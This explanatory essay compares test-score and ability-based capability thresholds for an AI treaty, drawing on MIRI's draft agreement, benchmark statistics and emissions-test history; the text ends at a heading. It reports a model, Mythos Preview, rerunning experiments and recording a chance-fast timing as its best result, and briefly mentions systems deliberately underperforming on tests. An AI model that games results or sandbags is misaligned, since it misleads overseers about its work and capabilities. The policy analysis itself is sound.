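# Defining a forbidden AI capability in a treaty by test score or by underlying ability

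## What a capability threshold is and the two ways to write one

Some researchers and campaigners want states to agree by treaty not to build artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a certain level of capability. Such a treaty needs a capability threshold, the level at which its prohibition or some lighter duty begins to apply. Drafters have two main ways of writing one. They can ban any system that reaches a given score on a named test, or they can describe an ability in words and ban any system that has it, whatever evidence shows that it does. The two wordings can cover different systems even when they look similar.

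In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a ban and supply a full draft text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The ban is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which nobody has built yet and which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An automated training process produces a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the system performs well, and nobody can read from those weights what the system will aim for in a new situation. People can correct a weak system that has the wrong aims, but they may get no chance to correct one that is capable enough to take power from them. Scher and colleagues would stop development well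 short of superintelligence, before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research, because such a system might cover the remaining distance in months or a few years. A national ban would cause only a short delay, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

Many experts think a catastrophe is unlikely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance lower. But a threshold can also serve governments worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass unemployment, and the draft openly seeks their support. It also acknowledges that the world would go without some useful AI.

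### A quantity, a value and a consequence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that works for any field of law. The regulator compares a quantity of interest with a set value and subjects whoever exceeds the value to more scrutiny. For example, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets get closer attention from the Federal Reserve. A children's product fails American safety law if a laboratory finds more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach.

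A threshold consists of a quantity, a value and a consequence. In a treaty that forbids a capability, the consequence is a ban. Because a ban is so severe, the quantity and value need to be chosen more carefully than they would be for a lighter consequence. A measure that is good enough to decide which companies must fill in a form may be far too rough to decide which systems may exist.

For AI, Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible quantities into four families: properties of the developer (number of employees), of the cost (computation used in training), of the model (performance on tests) and of the impact (number of users). Their default advice is to pick the quantity that matches the rule's purpose, which suggests a property of the model if the purpose is to stop dangerous abilities. Practical considerations can change that choice, including when the quantity first becomes measurable,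 whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check the result. They also warn that even well-chosen thresholds are imperfect, because most risks rise continuously while a threshold cuts at one point, and because a rule with a number in it tends to settle on whatever people can count. The thing counted is then a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what the rule is really about.

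### Two model clauses

Take the worry about AI that does AI research, and suppose that negotiators have an evaluation suite to go with it. An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, used to measure an AI system. This one has 200 tasks from the daily work of an AI laboratory, such as finding out why a training run failed or designing an experiment and writing up the result. The negotiators could write either of these clauses:

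> Clause A. No Party shall develop, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to develop, an AI system that scores at least 50% on the evaluation suite in the Annex.

> Clause B. No Party shall develop, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to develop, an AI system able to do the kind of work that the tasks in the Annex represent.

Clause A is test-based. Its quantity is the share of tasks solved and its value is 50%, so a system that solves 99 of the 200 tasks in the Annex is lawful and one that solves 100 is not. Clause B is ability-based. Its quantity is an ability, and instead of a number it has the words "able to carry out", which somebody will have to interpret. The Annex contains the same 200 tasks under Clause B, but there they illustrate the legal limit instead of fixing it.

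Clause A defines a breach by the test score. States may still dispute the evidence, such as whether the inspectors ran the right version of the system or followed the Annex's rules, but they don't have to establish what the system can do outside the suite. A system that scores 55% is illegal even if it turns out to be useless in a real laboratory. Clause B defines a breach by the underlying ability, so a score is one piece of evidence among several. Other evidence could include logs that show the system running experiments for weeks without help, or testimony from the staff who worked with it, so a system can be in breach of Clause B without ever having taken the test.

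Drink-driving law in many countries includes both kinds of offence: driving with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood, and driving while unfit through drink. A driver over the limit is guilty even if she drives well, and a court can still convict a driver under the limit if drinking has made her dangerous.

Clause B depends on its words keeping their meaning, and recent American practice gives some reason for concern. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes superintelligent AI as smarter than humans across the board, which makes the word a capability threshold that no current system has met. But President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "super intelligence" as whatever the term "artificial intelligence" already covers. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that if every AI system is a superintelligence, the word can no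 longer mark a threshold. Under that definition, a treaty that banned superintelligence and left the definition to national law would ban either every AI system or none.

### Two ways of being wrong

Whichever clause the negotiators choose, what they care about is the ability. Setting the ability against the score gives four cases.

| | Scores 50% or more | Scores below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | Clause A catches it, as intended | Clause A misses it |
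| Lacks the ability | Clause A catches it by mistake | Clause A leaves it alone, as intended |

Both errors do harm. If the treaty covers a system that lacks the forbidden ability, the developer loses a harmless and perhaps valuable product, and its government loses some faith in the treaty. If the treaty fails to cover a system that has the ability, what the parties set out to prevent has happened.

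Under Clause A, though, the test score settles whether a state has legally complied. If a state's laboratory builds a dangerous system that scores 45%, the state has complied, and other parties can only ask for a better Annex and wait for the change. Clause B can go wrong in the same two directions, but the error is in somebody's judgement about the facts, so new evidence can correct it without any change to the treaty. The weakness of Clause B is that the accused state can always contest that judgement.

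Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. Lowering the value in Clause A from 50% to 30% would miss fewer dangerous systems but catch more harmless ones, and raising it to 70% would do the reverse. Only a test suite that tracks the ability more closely can reduce both errors. Where to put the value therefore depends on how bad each error is, and people who agree about every measurement can still disagree about that. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a commentary on the numbers in the draft agreement, says that too low a limit would sacrifice a great deal of value, that too high a limit would be very dangerous, and that nobody knows how high is too high. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. The comparison is persuasive to those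 who believe the danger exists, but a government that doubts it will want a higher limit.

### Limiting computation instead

The numbers in that commentary are not test scores. They belong to a third option, which is to leave capability out of the operative limit and restrict the computation that goes into training. Training a model takes an enormous quantity of simple arithmetic, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has three bands:

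- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the state must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal, apart from special exemptions for things like medical technology or self-driving cars.

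Models that already exist when the agreement takes effect stay legal, but nobody may give them more than 10^23 operations of further training. A set of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 operations in roughly a week and 10^24 in two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, and the draft would have outlawed that training run.

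Scher and colleagues "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system," but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. MIRI likewise argues that developers learn a system's capabilities only once it exists, and that a dangerous system may by then be impossible to contain. A developer can, however, estimate the computation for a run before starting it, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the figure. A company is also unlikely to exceed a computation limit by accident, whereas it could easily exceed a capability limit that way.

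Clause A and Clause B both have this difficulty. They forbid developing a certain kind of system, but nobody can be sure of a breach until the system exists and can be examined.

Computation is still only a loose proxy for capability. Better data and better algorithms can make a model trained with less computation more capable than one trained with more, and developers can improve a model after its main training or let it compute for longer when it answers. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At a factor of three, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would fall below the 10^22 line, under which nobody has to report anything, in a little over four years. The draft agreement tries to counter this by banning research that would improve the algorithms, which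 is far more intrusive than a limit on training, and by letting the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for thirty days. A longer change needs approval from a council that begins with the United States and China as its only members, each with a veto. A sister version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits but gives the decision to a council of fifteen states, which decides by majority if it can't reach consensus.

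Bommasani and colleagues are less favorable to computation as a measure than the MIRI paper is. They advise against using it alone and think it works best as a first filter, an easy way to find the developers who deserve a closer look. The two differ partly because they have different consequences in mind. Their California study deals with duties such as disclosure and outside assessment, which a regulator can impose after training. A rule that must prevent a system from being built has to use something measurable beforehand.

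Article II of the draft agreement also defines superintelligence by ability, as AI with cognitive performance so far beyond the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the same article requires the parties to assume that unauthorised training over the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The agreement thus defines its subject by ability but uses the number of training operations to determine whether someone has broken it. A smaller clause, for training runs in the middle band of 10^22 to 10^24 operations, also relies on ability and sets no test score. Under it, the technical body may ask for copies of a model during training and halt the run if monitoring finds "worrisome" capabilities.

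### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty in force appears to contain a capability threshold for AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not forbid any level of capability. Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament have proposed superintelligence bills, but those would be national laws.

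The nearest thing to a negotiation is a British plan for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of these measures would ban AI above a set capability level. Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

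Negotiators would find little to copy in national laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidelines, strategies and pending bills of nineteen countries and the European Union up to 30 July 2026, excluding military and national-security rules. All twenty jurisdictions have some weight in AI policy, but none is home to a frontier developer. The review found 127 prohibitions, none of which defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Of these, 90 forbid a use of AI, 13 forbid a harmful outcome and 24 forbid a capability. Only a fifth of the capability prohibitions, about five, are binding, and two fifths name a means of detecting a breach, compared with roughly half on each measure for the prohibitions on use.

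Schwab and colleagues nonetheless see an advantage in prohibiting capabilities. Inspectors can test for a capability before a model's release, while a ban on a use can only be applied after somebody misuses the model. This is compatible with the MIRI paper's complaint that capability limits come too late, because the two claims concern different moments. A system already exists between the end of training and its release, though the public cannot yet use it. A limit that takes effect in that period is early enough if the danger comes from what users would do with the system, but it may not be if the danger comes from the system itself or from a developer who uses it privately to build the next one.

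Governments that fear the same capability have not described it in the same way. Schwab and colleagues found four formulations for loss of control over AI, no two of which share a threshold or a trigger. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and for switches that can stop a system in real time. India's guidelines require human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the European Union's code of practice contains an obligation not to proceed.

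## Defining the threshold as a test score

A test-based clause avoids these differences of wording by putting a number where the description would go. But Clause A, which bans any system that scores at least 50% on the suite in the Annex, does not yet have a single meaning. The same system can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on how somebody runs them. The negotiators would have to settle at least nine things first, and a first draft of their Annex might read:

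In one possible definition, the cut-off is a score of 50% on a test that uses only the 200 tasks in edition 1.0 of the suite. The treaty's technical body keeps these tasks secret and publishes 20 similar ones as samples. Its inspectors test the most capable version of the model that the developer holds, without its safety filters. The model works on a standard computer with a code editor, eight graphics chips and no internet connection. It gets one attempt at each task, with a limit of 24 hours and 10 million words of output per attempt. A program marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and two examiners settle disputed marks. The score is the number of passes divided by 200.

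Even careful developers vary these settings. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. One of the tests was Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles. Anthropic ran only 35 of them because of limits in its own infrastructure. It gave Mythos Preview 10 trials at each puzzle and gave three other models 30. It also warned that its figures might not match earlier ones, because it had found correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. These details matter little in a company's report, but under Clause A any of them could decide whether a model is legal.

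The tools and computing budget allowed in a test matter as much as its tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, warn that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) and how much computation the model may use while answering. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, define a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) by its data, metric, operational context and hardware. They want American export controls to be based on benchmarks instead of quantities of computation, and they would require each benchmark's makers to defend their claim about what it measures.

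If the technical body publishes the test tasks, developers can train on them, which makes the score a less reliable measure of capability. If it keeps the tasks secret, states have to obey a rule they cannot read in full. As a compromise, it could publish sample tasks and a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret ones, a short code that would reveal any later change to them. But the people who write the tasks will still know them, so each government will worry about the writers' nationality.

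Who runs the test matters for a similar reason. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue against letting AI companies assess themselves. They want independent auditors to choose their own measures rather than check those a company has picked. They would also attach conditions to every finding, so that it lapses automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. In a treaty, the obvious condition is that the developer has not changed the system since the test.

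### How many attempts

The number of attempts allowed per task can determine whether a system crosses the threshold, even if the system and the tasks stay the same. A system with a 10% chance of solving any given task on each attempt will score about 10% with one attempt per task, far below the 50% cut-off. If it gets ten independent attempts and a task counts as solved when any one succeeds, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it will score about 65%. Seven attempts per task are enough to take its expected score above 50%.

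A rule that required a correct answer in most of the ten attempts would instead lower the score. The same system would then get credit for a given task in about one of every 7,000 sets of ten attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A model may average 10% because it always solves 20 of the 200 tasks and never solves the rest, in which case extra attempts add nothing. Evaluators therefore have to measure the gap between the one-attempt and ten-attempt scores for each system, and negotiators can't write a standard correction into the Annex.

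The right scoring rule depends on what the parties fear. Somebody breaking into a computer network can try many times and will know when an attempt has worked, so a system that succeeds one time in ten is almost as useful to them as one that always succeeds. A laboratory that asks an AI for research results it can't easily check gets much less from a system that is right one time in ten. Parties worried about both uses would have to write two test suites with different rules, or accept a single rule that is wrong for one kind of task.

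### Scores near the line

Suppose a system gets one attempt at each task and solves 104 of the 200. Clause A makes it illegal. But another 200 tasks of the same kind might have given 96, and the system would have been lawful. The standard error measures this kind of chance variation: it is the typical distance between a measured score and the system's true rate, the share it would solve over an endless supply of similar tasks. For a system with a true rate of 50%, it is

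√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points, which is seven tasks.

The usual remedy is a guard band, a margin around the cut-off that allows for measurement error. For 95% confidence in one direction, multiply the standard error by 1.645, which gives 5.8 points, or between 11 and 12 tasks. A system that solves 112 or more has then shown that it crossed the line, because one with a true rate of only 50% would do so well about one time in twenty. A system that solves 88 or fewer has shown that it is below the line. Scores from 89 to 111 leave the matter undecided. (These figures use the bell curve as an approximation, and an exact calculation moves them by one task, to 113 and 87.)

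The calculation assumes that the 200 tasks are a sample from a larger pool. If the parties care only about these 200, the score varies between runs only because the system is inconsistent, and the standard error is smaller. For example, it is about 2.1 points for a system that solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Adding tasks also reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many tasks.

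The treaty must specify how to treat the undecided scores, from 89 to 111. If inspectors must show a breach, only scores of 112 or more are illegal, which benefits developers. A system with a true rate of 55% is over the limit, but it would go uncaught about 58% of the time. If developers must show compliance, any score above 88 is illegal, which protects the other parties. A system with a true rate of 45% is lawful, but its developer would lose it about 58% of the time. The statistics are the same, so the choice, like that of the cut-off itself, depends on which mistake a government fears more.

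The parties could instead order a second test for any score in the band, which would bring the total to 400 tasks and reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. They would have to fix the number of retests beforehand and count every result. Otherwise a developer could keep requesting retests until its system got a low enough score by chance. A system with a true rate of exactly 50% has about a 5% chance of solving 88 tasks or fewer in one run, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs on fresh tasks. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview exploit chance variation in this way after a user asked it to make some code run faster. When it had finished the work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded an unusually fast 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although the stable median was about 7.58.

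A guard band does not correct systematic error. If the testers use a poor scaffold, or the system underperforms on purpose, every score will be too low, and repeating the test will only make the wrong result look more certain.

### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* comes close to Clause A. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote it as a template for companies whose models are still behind the leading ones. It is an undated example draft, and its reference scores are out of date because they come from 2024 models, but its structure is still useful.

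To stay below the template's general threshold, a model must score below the stated level on every listed benchmark. The examples are two question-answering tests (MMLU and SimpleQA), a mathematics test (MATH) and a programming test (HumanEval). A second set of tests covers abilities relevant to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. If the model reaches any one of the scores, the company must test it more intensively and adopt any protections found necessary. The company must also do this if it has trained the model specially on biological data, whatever the model's scores.

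METR left the cut-offs blank but printed beside each one the scores of known models or human experts, as a guide to where a cautious company might set its own. On a test of laboratory protocols, for example, human experts got 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview got 73.1%. The o1-preview score is labelled "consensus@32", meaning it was based on 32 answers per question instead of one, and "post-mitigation", meaning OpenAI had already added its safety measures. A company that tested its own model once per question could not directly compare its result with 73.1%. Another reference score, for a programming test called LiveCodeBench, applies only to problems dated between 1 April and 1 June 2024.

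Requiring a model to stay below every score is also a strict way to combine the tests. The template lists eight tests as its main examples. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, a harmless model would set off at least one alarm about a third of the time. The figure would be lower in practice, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Averaging the eight scores would produce fewer false alarms, but a model that was excellent at cyberattacks and poor at everything else could then stay below the threshold.

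METR can be strict because a false alarm leads only to a closer look. It acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only "an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and sets the scores low for that reason. A treaty that copied the rule and attached a ban to it would ban products for which METR's template would require only more tests.

To account for changing systems, the template also requires a company that has crossed one of the lower thresholds to repeat its fuller evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a new model uses at least four times the effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in method) of the last model evaluated. The company may also change the benchmarks and scores if a committee approves two weeks ahead. States would have less freedom under a treaty, where amending a list usually requires the consent of other parties.

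### The case for a number

Despite these difficulties, certainty is a good argument for a test score. States that distrust one another need to know what they have promised and whether the others have kept their promises.

A developer that knows the test can plan its training to stay below the threshold. It can run the sample tasks on small models, plot their scores against the computation used in training, and estimate how large a model it can train before the score reaches 50%. METR asks companies to make this kind of forecast. Forecasting partly addresses the objection that a developer discovers a model's abilities only after building it. But it works badly when the small models score near zero, and Ho and colleagues point out that scores are especially hard to predict before they start to climb.

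A test score also treats rivals equally. An American and a Chinese system would attempt the same tasks on the same machine with the same budget, and inspectors could rerun the test if either government disputed the result. A judgement about ability is harder to recheck. In the April 2026 system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, mainly because staff had used the model heavily and did not think it close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic said the basis for this was inherently hard to make legible to outsiders. The conclusion may well have been right, but neither Chinese nor American inspectors would accept the experience of staff at the other country's companies as proof.

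The other advantage of a test score is speed. Inspectors could give the system all 200 tasks at once on separate machines and have a result within a few days. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's description of current practice, says that automated tests are relatively quick but often give an incomplete picture. Studies with human experts reveal more but take longer. Tests of long research projects are slow no matter how much of the work is automated. Outside evaluators who examined an early version of Mythos Preview had too little time to run many of the experiments they wanted.

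The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) makes the argument from certainty more precise in *Rules Versus Standards*. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, whereas a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, as when ruling on whether somebody drove at an unreasonable speed. Clause A is a rule in this sense and Clause B is a standard. Rules are usually harder to create, since somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but standards are usually harder to follow and apply, because everybody who wants to obey has to guess the answer and every adjudicator has to work it out again.

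A rule costs more to draft but saves money each time somebody applies it, so it is cheaper overall when the same question comes up often enough. If the extra drafting cost is D and the saving per case is s, the rule is worth having when it applies to more than D/s cases. Suppose that agreeing on the test suite costs $40 million more than agreeing on a description of the ability, and that a settled test saves $2 million of scientific and legal argument per system. The suite then breaks even at the twentieth system. If the parties have to replace it after two years, it has to be used on twenty systems in that time to break even.

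A treaty could apply often enough to justify a rule even though few companies build the most capable systems, because Kaplow counts the decisions of people trying to stay within the law as well as the disputes. Each time a laboratory saves an intermediate version of a model or plans a larger one, it might ask whether it may continue. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. For a ban on something that may be impossible to undo, this compliance matters more than the saving in legal costs. Treaties also often lack a court that can summon an unwilling state, so what a standard requires may never be decided.

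Kaplow also distinguishes the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. The common complaint that rules catch too much and too little may apply to a rule only because it is simple, since a rule with many conditions can follow its purpose closely. On this view, the errors of Clause A are a reason to add more tasks, and more kinds of task, to the test suite. That works well where the lawmaker could find the right answer by spending more money. With AI, part of the answer doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows which tasks will mark the dangerous ability three years from now.

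Defining the threshold as a score also still requires judgment, but at an earlier stage, when someone chooses the tasks and so decides what counts as dangerous. Gupta and Reddie ask who should have that power and who may contest it. They propose a testing body that is independent of the companies, open about how it builds its tests, and governed partly by outside researchers and civil society. Politics can also undo a precise rule. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued limits on exports of chips and AI models, with thresholds in exact amounts of computation. Within four months a new administration had announced that it would rescind them. Gupta and Reddie blame the lack of any agreed definition of the harm, which left officials free to treat the limits as a matter of trade. If they are right, a treaty that uses a score should also state what harm the score is meant to prevent.

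### When the tests age

Most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, meaning that strong systems all score close to the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. METR's template gives Cybench as one possible test of skill at cyberattacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle that Anthropic gave it, in all ten trials, and the company said the test was no longer informative enough about its best models.

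Saturation is less of a problem for a ban than for a ranking. If everyone obeys Clause A, no system scores above 50%, and tests distinguish best between systems that score near the middle of the range. Saturation is most dangerous before the treaty takes effect. Negotiators might choose a test suite on which the best systems score 20%, and find by ratification that half a dozen products on sale score 80%. They would then have to ban the products, exempt them or start again.

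A test also ages in other ways while a treaty is in force. Tasks leak, and systems begin to pass because they have seen the answers. AI research itself changes, so a task about repairing a 2026-style training run may be a poor measure of the ability to do AI research in 2030. Models also gain new abilities, such as computer use and extended reasoning, which the Frontier Model Forum says may need separate assessment even when a model looks weaker on the older tests.

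The obvious remedy is to keep writing new tasks, and Gupta and Reddie propose a permanent programme of live tests whose results would update the legal limits. But each new suite needs a new cut-off. If the new tasks are harder, 50% on them is a looser limit than 50% on the old ones. States with laboratories near the cut-off would argue over how much looser, so the parties would have to renegotiate the treaty with each new suite.

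### A scale that links many tests

The strongest repair takes the cut-off away from any particular suite. The parties would fix a level of ability on a common scale and then work out what score on each suite corresponds to it. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exam papers, and psychologists developed item response theory to solve it. In the version that concerns AI, the expected score on a suite is

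P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the suite and a is its slope, which sets how fast scores rise as ability does. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose the treaty bans systems with an ability above 1, and the slope is 1. On a suite of difficulty 0, a system exactly at the limit would score 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. On a harder suite of difficulty 2, it would score 27%. The technical body could replace the first suite with the second and lower the cut-off from 73% to 27% without changing the legal limit. A state that objected would have to dispute the difficulty estimate, which is a question of evidence.

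The formula also shows how much saturation reduces precision. With 200 tasks and a slope of 1, the standard error of a system's estimated ability is about 0.14 at a score of 50% and about 0.51 at a score of 98%, roughly three and a half times as large. The best suite for a treaty therefore has a difficulty close to the limit.

Researchers already build such scales. Ho and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. No model has to take every test, but enough models must have taken both of any two tests to link them. The resulting order broadly matches what users would expect, with GPT-5 at 2.65, GPT-4o at 1.77 and the first GPT-4 at 1.60.

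They also compared the scale with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is good evidence that the scale captures something broader than any one test, but weaker evidence about real work, since time horizons also come from tests. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that both measures may share the same distortions.

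Epoch AI maintains a public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anthropic has its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and used it alongside a capability threshold. Part of the question about Mythos Preview was whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. The index had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Anthropic attributed the faster rise to human research, mainly on the basis of interviews with the people involved. So even a developer with far more data than any inspector would have did not decide by the index alone. Anthropic still tracks the index in a later system card, which covers Claude Opus 5.

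For a treaty, a test's slope (how quickly scores rise with capability) matters as well as its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model with an index value of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while one at 140 should score 39% and 25%. If negotiators applied a 60% cut-off from one test to the other because the two are equally hard, they would unknowingly change the level of capability the treaty allows.

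All these scales use one number to describe a system's ability, but Ho and colleagues say one number can't describe it. Claude models did better than the researchers' formula predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that uses images. For a ban, the main risk is missing a system with one dangerous skill and few others. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low index value despite being very capable in their own field.

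A scale for a single field is closer to what a treaty needs. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scales for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, the last with 34 extra benchmarks. But Epoch AI sets them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show how fast ability in one field is growing over the long run. A limit meant to last for years would need a field scale with its own fixed points. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, fits four kinds of skill at once. It also includes human results, because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Human results would help define any limit that refers to human ability, such as the level of an expert researcher. The general index doesn't include them, and Epoch AI notes that its difficulty scores reflect how hard benchmarks are for AI.

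The score also depends on which tests are chosen. If somebody splits one benchmark into two similar halves, the method used by Ho and colleagues gives it roughly double the weight. A state that wanted a lower score for its own systems could press for more tests of the things they do badly. Using results for individual questions would remove the effect of splitting a benchmark. Ho and colleagues lacked such results for many public benchmarks, but treaty inspectors would have them for their own suite.

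A model's value on the index can also change over time. The index has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. It recalculates the whole scale as results arrive, and says that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. Under a treaty that used the index, a lawful system could become illegal because somebody had tested a different one. The parties could prevent that by freezing the difficulty and slope of each suite when they adopt it. They would also have to keep working copies of some older systems so that they could run both the old and new suites on the same systems.

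A ban would make it hard to extend the scale upwards. To measure the difficulty of a suite, researchers need systems that solve a fair share of it. Lawful systems just below the limit would solve almost half of a suite set at the limit, so researchers could still measure its difficulty. If the parties later wanted to raise the limit, they would need harder suites, on which every lawful system would score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates difficulty in that situation. An overestimate would make each system that took the new suite look more able than it is, so the raised limit would in practice be lower than the parties had agreed.

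## Vehicle emissions limits that held in the laboratory and failed on the road

European car law has tied legal emissions limits to a laboratory test since 1970, and few test-based limits have produced as much evidence of how companies behave under them. Before selling a new type of car, a manufacturer had to show that the car emitted no more than a set amount of each regulated pollutant during a standard drive on rollers. The cars passed, but on the road many diesels emitted several times the limit. Engines differ from AI systems in obvious ways, which limits the comparison.

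The evidence concerns two gases under different rules. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) harm people's health, and every type of car had to stay below a fixed NOx limit. Carbon dioxide (CO2) warms the climate, and a car's CO2 emissions rise in step with its fuel use. A 2009 regulation set a target for the average CO2 emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sold. The same test measured both gases.

### Twenty minutes on rollers

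A test cycle is the fixed driving pattern a vehicle follows in the laboratory while technicians measure its emissions for approval. Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) from 2000 and began replacing it with a newer cycle in 2017. The English judge Cockerill (2026) describes the procedure in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a judgment on claims by about 1.6 million diesel car owners.

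Technicians first drove the car through the faster part of the cycle three times, then left it for at least six hours in a room at 20 to 30°C. They then put it on rollers that simulated road resistance, and a driver followed a speed line on a screen. The driver completed a 195-second town section with a top speed of 50 km/h four times, then a 400-second section that briefly reached 120 km/h. The drive covered 11 km. Its sharpest acceleration was 0.833 metres per second squared, at which a car takes 33 seconds to reach 100 km/h from standstill.

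The laboratory collected the exhaust gases in a bag and divided the amount of each by the distance driven. It then multiplied the result by two factors. One accounted for the bursts of pollution when a diesel's soot filter burns itself clean, which seldom happens during a test. The other accounted for wear over 160,000 km. A diesel car's NOx result could be no more than 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under Euro 6. If the laboratory ran three tests, one could exceed the limit by up to 10% as long as the average was below it. A car could also exceed the limit during parts of a test, because only the average for the whole test counted.

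If the car passed, one national authority's approval allowed the manufacturer to sell that type throughout the European Union.

### The carbon dioxide gap

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) uses fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries to show how far official CO2 values moved away from emissions on the road. Most of the researchers work at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. The records came from 15 sources, including fuel cards, company fleets, motoring magazines and websites where drivers log their fuel use. For each car, the researchers subtracted the official value from the road value and divided the difference by the official value.

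The average gap between laboratory and road results was about 8% for cars built in 2001 and 39% for those built in 2017. Data from the German website Spritmonitor, which cover the longest period, show a gap of 7% in 2001, 21% in 2010, 24% in 2011 and 37% in 2017. The gap grew fastest after 2007 and levelled off after 2015. By then the average driver was paying about €400 a year more for fuel than the laboratory figures implied.

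People who log their fuel may not be typical drivers, but Tietge and colleagues argue that any such bias would be roughly constant, so it could not make the gap rise over time. The gap rose in all their samples. In 2017 it was larger for company cars (42%) than for private cars (36%), but it had risen for both.

Official CO2 emissions fell by about 1% a year until 2007 and by about 3% a year after that, and manufacturers met the 2015 target of 130 grams per kilometre two years early. The gap between laboratory and road emissions grew most in the same period, so part of the faster decline happened only in the laboratory.

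### Three causes of divergence

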